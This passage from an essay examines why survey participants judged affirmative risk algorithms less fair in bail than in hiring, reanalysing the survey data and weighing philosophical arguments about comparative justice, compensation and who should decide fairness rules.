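The simplest version of the danger explanation does not easily account for people's views of the discriminatory algorithm, which also releases some people for reasons other than their records. The explanation works better if people assume that members of privileged groups are safer. *Race and Punishment*, a 2014 report from The Sentencing Project, describes how white Americans strongly associate crime with Black people and Latinos. Someone who makes that association might fear the affirmative algorithm's releases but not the discriminatory algorithm's, even after reading that the defendants had similar records.

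Researchers could test this by varying the danger within each setting. They could ask about a bail algorithm for defendants whose only risk is missing a hearing, which the Public Safety Assessment scores separately from new arrests, and about a hiring algorithm for school bus drivers. If danger matters, people should be more tolerant of the affirmative algorithm in the first case than they are for bail in general, and less tolerant in the second than they are for hiring in general.

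### Do people think bail is less fair than hiring?

Lima and colleagues report that participants considered bail decisions more unfair than hiring decisions, yet the affirmative algorithm did worse in bail. This seems to contradict the idea that people accept a correction most readily where they see the most injustice, but the difference in perceived unfairness is less certain than it sounds.

About 400 people in each experiment rated how fair such decisions are in their country, from −3 to 3. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

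| Aspect of fairness | Hiring | Bail | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure (consistent, unbiased, accurate, ethical) | −0.54 (1.34) | −0.72 (1.48) | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Outcomes (similar people have the same chance) | −0.73 (1.61) | −0.80 (1.68) | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Respect and dignity | −0.10 (1.51) | −0.37 (1.49) | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| Fairness in general | −0.53 (1.52) | −0.69 (1.63) | 0.16 | 1.4 |

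For respect and dignity, for example, with 403 people in hiring and 402 in bail:

SE = √(1.51²/403 + 1.49²/402) = 0.1057

z = 0.27 / 0.1057 = 2.6

This is the only one of the four differences that exceeds ordinary sampling error. It also narrowly passes 2.5, the stricter threshold under a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

But half of these people had just read two paragraphs about the history of discrimination, which lowered ratings more in bail than in hiring. Because the two halves were the same size, each half's average is the overall average plus or minus half of the text's effect. The next table shows how much less fair bail seemed than hiring in each half.

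| Aspect of fairness | Answered the questions only | Read the history first |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Respect and dignity | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Fairness in general | −0.01 | 0.33 |

People who hadn't read the history rated bail and hiring about equally fair. None of the differences between their ratings is statistically significant, and they rated bail slightly fairer on outcomes. Nearly all of the apparent gap between the domains comes from people who had just learned about discrimination. The bail sample was a little more conservative, which may have hidden a small real difference, but these results are not good evidence that Americans normally regard bail as more unjust than hiring.

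So perceived injustice doesn't explain why people judged the affirmative algorithm differently in bail and hiring. The comparison doesn't do much to refute the general idea that people want more correction where they see more injustice, because they saw equal injustice in both domains. The bail participants who read the history provide a tougher test of that idea, because they thought worse of the courts but did not support the affirmative algorithm noticeably more.

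Perceived injustice might still help explain who accepts preference in bail decisions. Peffley and colleagues note that more than two-thirds of Black Americans, but only a quarter to a third of white Americans, agreed that the justice system was biased against Black people. Non-white participants in the paired experiments also rated the affirmative bail algorithm higher than white participants did. Lima and colleagues put their data online, so another researcher could check whether the individuals who thought bail least fair also liked the affirmative algorithm most.

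### Equal treatment by the state

A bail decision can put someone in jail, which is harsher than being turned down for a job. People may let a company use some discretion in choosing its staff but expect a court to apply one rule to everybody.

This would explain why the promise of equal treatment seems to have raised fairness ratings more in bail than in hiring, which most of the other explanations don't address.

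But if people value equal treatment more in court, they should also be harsher there on any departure from it, including one that favours privileged groups. The results give this prediction little support, since the discriminatory algorithm lost only 0.12 points more in bail than in hiring. Its ratings may have had little room to fall, because it was already the least popular algorithm in both experiments.

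The questions about respect and dignity come closest to showing directly whether people think courts have a stronger duty than employers to treat people alike, since they concern how an institution treats the individual it is judging. Bail did worse than hiring on these questions, but mostly among people who had read about discrimination. People can also think that courts treat defendants with little respect without thinking that courts have this stronger duty.

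A study could test whether people demand more equality from the state by having participants read about the same algorithm choosing clerks for either a private company or a government department. If people do hold the state to a higher standard, they should object more to the department's group preference. If they judge the two alike, the power to imprison might still separate bail from hiring, since neither employer has it.

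### Familiarity

Americans have had decades to get used to affirmative action at work. Albach traces the term to Executive Order 10925, signed in 1961, which set up a Committee on Equal Employment Opportunity. Bail has no comparable history. Lima and colleagues chose it partly because people don't usually consider it a place for affirmative action, and they explained to the bail participants what bail is. According to Palo Alto University, Scurich and Krauss found that Californians were largely unaware of their state's bail reform less than a year before it was due to take effect.

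An affirmative bail algorithm may therefore seem strange to people, which could lower its rating. But unfamiliarity gives people no reason to value equal treatment more in bail than in hiring, so it could explain only part of the difference.

This explanation also predicts that opinion will follow politics more closely in hiring than in bail. People who have heard years of argument about preference in hiring know which side their party is on, but they have to work out for themselves what to think about preference in bail. The paired experiments found this pattern, although the difference between the domains could be due to chance.

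New opinions should also be easier to change. In studies of bail, Nyarko and colleagues' passage changed many minds, but Lima and colleagues' history text didn't. Nobody seems to have tested the passage's argument on opinions about hiring.

People can be familiar with a policy and still dislike it, as polls on preferential hiring show, so familiarity might just as easily have made the hiring participants dislike the affirmative algorithm.

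Lima and colleagues asked participants whether they had worked in law or human resources but didn't report how those who had done so judged the algorithms. If people judge bail differently because affirmative action is unfamiliar there, those with legal experience should judge the two domains more alike. A new experiment could also use a non-court setting where affirmative action is unfamiliar, such as a private landlord choosing tenants. If the same explanation holds, people should react to group preference there much as they do in bail.

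### Who comes to mind

Participants had to imagine which groups the algorithm favoured. They thought of racial and low-income groups more often in the bail study, and of women and LGBTQ+ people more often in the hiring study. Lima and colleagues think race is more prominent in people's minds when they consider criminal justice than when they consider hiring, because public debate about hiring discrimination also covers gender and sexual orientation. The bail study's introduction may also have made participants think of poverty, because it explained that a defendant has to put up money.

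If people object more to helping racial minorities than to helping women, that could lower the affirmative algorithm's rating in bail. In a survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people were more reluctant to let a bail algorithm use race than gender, but the question was about using these traits to make predictions, not to favour anyone.

The groups people named seem to differ too little between bail and hiring to explain the ratings. Mentions of women or men were about 15 percentage points less common in bail. For this alone to produce the 0.77-point difference, the fairness penalty would have to be about 5 points smaller among people who mentioned women or men than among everyone else (0.77 / 0.15), on a scale that runs only from 0 to 6. Mentions of racial groups were just 5 percentage points more common in bail, so the same calculation for race requires a gap of about 15 points, which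 is impossible on that scale.

However, the researchers counted whether people mentioned a group, not which group they thought of first. Someone who named both women and Black people might still have pictured a female engineer when reading about hiring and a young Black man when reading about bail.

The affirmative algorithm's fairness rating fell further below that of equal treatment in bail than in hiring, by about 1.0 point more among white participants and 0.3 more among non-white participants. The difference between the two groups could be chance (z is about 1.1). If it held up in a larger sample, it would count against the familiarity explanation, which gives no obvious reason for the groups to differ. It would fit race salience, but also some white people's fear of Black defendants.

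A study could help separate these two explanations by naming the group that benefits. Participants could read that a bail or hiring algorithm favours Black people, or that it favours women. If acceptance differs between bail and hiring only because people picture different groups, the difference should disappear whenever both vignettes name the same group. If people fear Black defendants in particular, the difference should remain when the algorithm favours Black people and shrink when it favours women, whom many people already expect to commit fewer crimes.

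## Is there a good reason to hold the two decisions to different standards?

A court has a stronger duty than an employer to correct scores that are unfair to a group, because an inflated score can keep a defendant in jail. It also has stronger reasons not to be lenient towards a group whose scores are accurate. So whether people were right to judge the affirmative algorithm more harshly in bail depends on which of these policies they had in mind, and the vignette did not specify which.

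### What a person is due

In his 1974 essay *Noncomparative Justice*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two ways of working out what someone is due. Comparative justice depends on other people, as when an employee's fair share of a bonus pool depends on how many others earned a share. Noncomparative justice depends only on facts about the person. For example, we can tell that an innocent man shouldn't be in prison without knowing what happened to anyone else.

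A bail decision, like the punishment of an innocent man, seems able to wrong someone regardless of how others are treated. Since the law presumes that a defendant is innocent, he has a claim to go home if his risk is low, and jailing everyone else too doesn't answer that claim. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give the example of a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats them all equally but still wrongs many of them.

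An applicant's claim to a job is mostly comparative. A score of 78 doesn't entitle anyone to an interview, because whether it is high enough depends on who else applied. But applicants also have some noncomparative claims. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) mentions software for scoring video interviews that gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Even if an employer used that software on every applicant, each of them could complain that its scores had nothing to do with the job.

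Some philosophers make a similar distinction between punishment and the distribution of goods. Samuel Scheffler thinks that what an offender deserves depends only on facts about him, while a just share of resources depends on other people too. Thomas Hurka disagrees in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014), arguing that desert also has a comparative side. Neither view settles the question of bail, which isn't supposed to be a punishment.

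Narayanan thinks that researchers on algorithmic fairness pay too much attention to how people fare relative to one another. The dispute over COMPAS, for instance, was mainly about its false positive rate, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Equal rates would not have settled whether the tool was just, because people have long disagreed about whether a state may lock someone up for a crime it expects him to commit.

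Narayanan also describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime can justify detention. In their view, no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

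If they are right, the 30% limit in the earlier example is far too low, and most of the people detained under it have a claim to release. An affirmative algorithm that frees eight of them gives those eight what they are due. Its fault is leaving the others in jail. A white defendant could fairly object, but the remedy would be to release him too.

### One risk, two limits

Comparative justice also matters in court. Feinberg thought it applies whenever an official administers a general rule, because the official owes the same treatment to everyone the rule covers. So a defendant has a claim to be released if his risk is low, and also to face the same risk limit as everyone else.

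The earlier court, with a limit of 35% for one group and 30% for everyone else, keeps a white defendant with a 32% risk in jail. If the right limit is 35%, the court has wronged him. If it is 30%, the court hasn't wronged him, but it has freed eight people it should have detained by its own standard. When risk is all the judge may consider, it is hard to see how both limits could be right.

One possible answer is that justice doesn't fix an exact limit. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons makes this point about sentencing in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* (2016). If any sentence from three to five years is consistent with what an offender deserves, a judge can choose any of them without violating the offender's noncomparative rights. Perhaps any limit between 30% and 40% is likewise acceptable. A court that used 30% for one group and 35% for another would then give every defendant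 at least what he was due. The man with a 32% risk would still have a comparative complaint, because he is in jail and someone just like him is not.

If a defendant complains that he was jailed while another man was released, a court can release him too, jail the other man, or choose a risk limit in between. A court with empty jail beds can raise the limit to 35% for everybody, but an employer with time for only ten interviews can't resolve a similar complaint by interviewing more applicants.

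An employer has a limited number of jobs to fill, but a court has no set number of defendants it can release. This is probably the best reason to ask more of a court than of an employer. If the court considers a 32% risk acceptable in one man, it should be able to explain why it won't release another whose risk is no higher.

The court could argue that a higher limit for everyone would lead to too many crimes. If 20 defendants from other groups had risks between 30% and 35%, averaging 32.5%, releasing them would add 6.5 expected reoffences to the 2.6 from the favoured group. But the court would then be treating the amount of crime the public will tolerate as a fixed total and using it to release defendants from one group, so defendants would be competing after all, for shares of that total instead of jail beds.

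Some people may object to a racial limit even if nobody loses anything by it. Kenneth Simons doubts that this is the main objection of those who oppose affirmative action. He thinks they dislike seeing minority applicants get an advantage over white applicants in competition for jobs or university places. He imagines a case without such competition, in which a tax office makes Black people file on 1 April and white people on 15 April, then swaps the dates every year. He finds this troubling too, but largely because of the history of racial inequality.

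If he is right about opponents' motives, people should mind group preference less where they aren't competing. But participants in the paired experiments seem to have minded it at least as much in bail as in hiring. They may have seen defendants as rivals, or they may have objected to unequal limits regardless of competition. In *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, a reply to him, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that US equal protection law contains both a comparative and a noncomparative idea of discrimination. Someone who holds the noncomparative idea can oppose any use of race without having to identify anyone who loses by it.

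### Who should pay for preference in hiring?

In 1973, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published *Preferential Hiring*, a defence of universities that chose a woman or a Black candidate over an equally qualified white man. She argued that the community owed women and Black people amends for having excluded them. She restricted her defence to ties, though she suggested it could also cover cases in which the white man was better qualified.

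When one person wrongs another, justice normally requires the wrongdoer to make up for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, Bill steals Alice's computer, while Charles is richer than he deserves to be. Alice has a claim against Bill but no such claim to one of Charles's computers, even if taking it would make the overall distribution fairer. The man rejected for a job seems to be in much the same position as Charles, because he may have done nothing wrong.

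Thomson conceded that few young white men had personally wronged anyone, but she thought they had gained from the community's wrongs. Some had got places in school that might otherwise have gone to others, and all had the confidence of knowing that the community fully accepted them. She therefore thought it not wholly inappropriate for them to bear the burden.

In *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, also from 1973, Thomas Nagel argued instead that justice didn't require preference, but that preference wasn't seriously unjust either. He reasoned that people don't deserve the talents they are born with, so a system that gives the best jobs and pay to the most able is already unjust for reasons unrelated to race. The rejected man therefore loses something he never had a very strong claim to.

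Robert Simon replied to Thomson in 1974. He objected that preferential hiring compensates people in proportion to their ability, when it should do so in proportion to their injury. It helps people able to compete for a university post, and discrimination has probably hurt them less than it hurt people who never reached a university. The burden also falls unevenly, because a white professor who got his job when universities excluded women keeps it, while a young man who applies today bears the burden in his place. *Equality and preferential treatment* (Cohen, Nagel and Scanlon, 1977) reprinted all three essays.

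Robert Simon's objection shows that preference is a clumsy form of compensation, but not that a tie-breaker seriously wrongs the loser, who gives up only an even chance in a coin toss. The objection is stronger against a bonus that lets the employer pass over someone with a better score. It doesn't apply to an employer that adds points because its scores underrate a group, since that employer isn't trying to compensate anyone.

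### Who pays in bail?

When there is room in the jail, leniency toward one defendant doesn't harm another, so the argument no longer involves Charles. The people harmed are crime victims, and Thomson's reply doesn't work for them. Someone robbed by a released defendant may have gained nothing from biased policing, and may even belong to the group that the court wants to compensate. Nagel's reply doesn't help either, because a person's claim to be safe from robbery doesn't depend on talent.

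On the other hand, every release puts the public at some risk, and a court would free a defendant with a 29% risk without asking his possible victims. In a city of 100,000 people, 2.6 additional reoffences would raise the average resident's chance of becoming a victim by about 1 in 38,000, if each offence harmed one person. Governments often impose risks of that size for a good enough reason, as when they set speed limits. But the average is misleading, because most of the risk probably falls on the neighbourhoods where the released defendants live.

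Robert Simon's complaint about who benefits is weaker in bail. Preference in hiring goes to people who are already strong candidates, but leniency in bail goes to people who are just above the risk limit, often because they have several arrests. These people are the most likely to have suffered if the police arrest members of their group too readily. The compensation is still rough, because a man who committed every offence on his record gains as much as a man whom the police kept stopping for no reason.

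The wrongdoer is also easier to identify in bail. If police and courts have treated a group unjustly, the state is in Bill's position and should make amends. But when a released defendant hurts someone, the victim bears most of the harm, not the state. To make amends at its own expense, the state could compensate people it had wrongly jailed or fund enough supervision to release more people safely.

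### The case for group-conscious courts

The legal scholar Paul Butler extended the case for affirmative action from jobs to courts in his 1997 article *Affirmative Action and the Criminal Law*, arguing that the usual reasons for it also support race-conscious treatment of Black people in criminal justice. He reasoned that if a university may consider race to make up for past discrimination and its lasting effects, so may a court, because the criminal justice system has its own long history of discrimination.

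People who accept group preference in hiring but reject it in bail need to justify the difference. They can reply that a court can level up, meaning it can treat one group better without treating another worse, or that leniency puts victims at risk. This is less of a challenge for the many Americans who oppose preference in both.

People might also reply that defendants deserve their risk scores. Kelly (2018), in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, doubts that courts can punish people according to what they deserve when disadvantaged groups face a different chance of punishment. The reply is even weaker in bail, where the court hasn't convicted the defendant and shouldn't ask what he deserves.

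Marilyn Zhang's 2022 paper *Affirmative Algorithms* defends affirmative bail algorithms. Zhang rejects the common assumption that fairness means equal accuracy for every group. The paper starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that people should be able to live together as equals and that everyone needs certain basic capabilities to do so. Zhang argues that in an unjust society, detention damages those capabilities more for Black defendants than for white ones, so pretrial algorithms should lower Black defendants' risk scores.

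We can restate the argument using Corbett-Davies and colleagues' rule, under which the risk limit depends on the harm of detention. Suppose one man would lose his job and flat if jailed, making his detention as bad as 0.38 crimes, while another would keep both, making his detention as bad as 0.30 crimes. A court that cares equally about harm to each man should then release the first at any risk below 38% and the second only below 30%, so the first man's higher limit reflects equal concern rather than leniency.

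However, this is a reason to change the limit rather than the score. If the court lowers the score itself, the judge gets a false estimate of the man's risk. The same score would then mean different probabilities of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Green (2021) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that US antidiscrimination law would generally bar proposals with that effect.

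Race is also only a rough guide to how much harm jail would do. The court could instead ask each defendant about his job, home and children, which would also help a white man about to lose his flat. A supporter of Zhang's view might answer that some of the harm falls on other people. Narayanan mentions the worry that detention has spillover effects on communities where many people are already incarcerated. A defendant's answers wouldn't reveal that harm, but his address would probably be a better guide to it than his race.

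Changing a risk score may not change who is released, either. According to research that Narayanan quotes, white defendants gained more than Black defendants when Kentucky introduced risk assessment, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, Black and white defendants gained about equally. An affirmative algorithm could do little for Black defendants if the judges they face ignore it.

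### The case for one rule

The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued in *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997) that officials should generally keep race out of criminal justice. He applied this both to police who treat Black people as more suspicious and to Butler's earlier proposal that Black jurors should sometimes acquit guilty Black defendants. He thought the legal system had harmed Black Americans most by failing to protect them from crime. Leniency towards Black offenders could make that failure worse, because most of their victims are Black.

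Kennedy later defended racial affirmative action in his 2013 book *For Discrimination*. So a person can support affirmative action elsewhere and still want criminal courts to ignore race, without arguing that applicants compete with each other and defendants don't.

Whether leniency would hurt Black neighbourhoods overall depends on how bad detention is compared with crime. Suppose the eight released defendants and their victims all come from the same neighbourhood. If a detention is as bad as 0.3 crimes, the neighbourhood loses slightly, as in the earlier example. If a detention is as bad as 0.6 crimes, the eight releases avoid harm equal to 4.8 crimes, and the neighbourhood is clearly better off. Its residents may be better placed than a court to judge which figure is closer to the truth.

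The objection from equality before the law doesn't depend on the number of crimes. Someone turned down by one employer can apply to another, but a defendant can't choose a different court. If the court jails a white man and frees a Black man with the same, equally accurate risk score, it owes the white man an explanation. It can't truthfully say his risk was too high, because it released someone with the same risk. The explanation is his race, and few people would accept that as a reason for being in jail. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the US Supreme Court has increasingly insisted since the mid-1970s that the state should not classify people by race.

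The objection is much weaker against correction. The Black defendant whose race-blind score was 34%, but whose true risk was 27%, is entitled to release under the limit that applies to everyone. He would be entitled to it even if there were no other defendants, and a court that leaves him in jail to keep race out of the formula denies him that. An applicant whose score is 7 points too low also has a complaint, but he has lost only a chance at one job.

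Correcting scores by race still relies on an average, so it may also lower the score of a Black defendant whose arrests were all justified. A court should therefore want good evidence that the scores are wrong, and should use more specific information if it can, such as what each arrest was for.

### Does public opinion show what is right?

Public opinion might count as evidence. If many people feel it is wrong to hold two equally risky men to different limits, they may have noticed something that a theory of compensation leaves out.

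The paired experiments provide little evidence about whether people think bail and hiring should have different standards, because each participant saw only one setting and nobody was asked that question. Some people who would react differently to the two vignettes when seeing them separately might decide, on seeing them side by side, that their reactions were inconsistent.

Nyarko and colleagues found that opinions on race in bail tools can also shift after people read two paragraphs of information. That doesn't make the opinions worthless, since a person who changes her mind on learning a relevant fact has probably improved her judgment. But these participants were given only one side of the argument.

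It is harder to know what to do when opinion divides according to who stands to gain. In the paired experiments, non-white participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm fairer than the discriminatory one, but white participants did not. The affirmative algorithm led by 0.25 points overall in a sample that was two-thirds white. It would have led by about 0.45 in a sample that was half white, but the share of white participants in a survey can't determine which algorithm is fairer.

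We can't settle the disagreement by dismissing one group as self-interested, because the other group has interests too. Experience may also explain part of the gap, if people who have dealt more with the police know more about how arrests happen. It seems safer to give most weight to what the groups agree on despite their different interests. On average, both rated the equal-treatment algorithm fairer than the affirmative one.

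### Who should have a say?

Even if the public is wrong, people may be entitled to a say in the rules that govern them. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that choosing a measure of fairness means choosing between competing values, so the choice is political as well as technical. Wong borrows a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed for rationing health care. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, which fair-minded people must be able to accept as relevant. Others must be able to challenge the decision and get it revised, and someone must enforce these requirements.

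A survey can't replace this procedure, because participants don't have to give reasons or listen to anyone else's. An algorithm's popularity doesn't show whether a court met all of Wong's conditions in adopting it.

Courts probably need this kind of public justification more than private employers do, because they jail people in the public's name. An employer has to obey the law and should be able to explain itself to applicants, but it doesn't need the public's agreement to choose its staff. Courts would have to justify an equal-treatment bail algorithm too, since somebody also has to choose its risk limit.

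There are also things a majority shouldn't decide. A defendant whose true risk is low enough that he is due release keeps that claim even if most people would prefer a race-blind formula. Public opinion should therefore count for more when a court is considering leniency than when it is correcting a mistake.

*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fair system must pass formal checks and also seem fair to the people it judges, who otherwise won't trust it or consider it legitimate. The proposal is a research plan and hasn't been tested yet. In bail, it would give defendants' views more weight than those of the average survey participant. It would be odd to leave out possible victims, but they might well disagree with the defendants, and the paper doesn't explain how to settle such a disagreement.

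Green is more sceptical of approaches like Wong's. He argues that when Wong and other scholars ask reformers to choose between competing definitions of fairness, or to balance them, the result is narrow reforms that leave unjust institutions in place. He would rather reduce the inequalities that give some groups higher scores, and make a high score less harmful to the people who get one. For example, if a high score led to a free ride to court instead of jail, the choice of definition would matter less. But such reforms take time and money, and judges have to decide whom to jail in the meantime.

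Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, would leave more to the designers. They imagine a court system choosing among three pretrial tools. The first is fairly accurate but more likely to overstate the risk of Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors overall. The third avoids both problems by collecting more sensitive personal data. If the law doesn't rank accuracy, fairness and privacy, they would accept any tool whose designers had weighed the trade-offs carefully. That seems reasonable for a company choosing whom to interview, but less satisfying for a defendant, who may want to know who decided that his privacy mattered less than accuracy.

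### Public opinion as an obstacle

Public opinion may also matter because it can stop a policy. Narayanan argues that a fairness rule the public dislikes will meet fierce resistance, however brilliant its philosophical defence. Scholars who want such a rule should therefore try to change people's minds, which Narayanan thinks they have generally avoided doing.

Ratings on a six-point scale are a poor guide to how much resistance to expect, because they don't show who would campaign or change their vote. In Britain, politicians forced a delay to the guideline on pre-sentence reports, although no pollster seems to have asked the public about it.

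Narayanan also recalls a 2017 warning from the researcher Solon Barocas that many efforts to make algorithms fair might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance if people found out. Someone who saw public opinion only as an obstacle might want to keep this hidden. For example, a court could leave race out of its algorithm but choose other inputs because they favoured Black defendants. People might even approve, since most of Harrison and colleagues' participants thought it fair when a race-blind algorithm released more Black defendants than white ones.

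Wong's conditions rule this out, because nobody can challenge a reason that the court has hidden. The white defendant with a 32% risk would still be in jail because of his race, and he would have no way of finding out.
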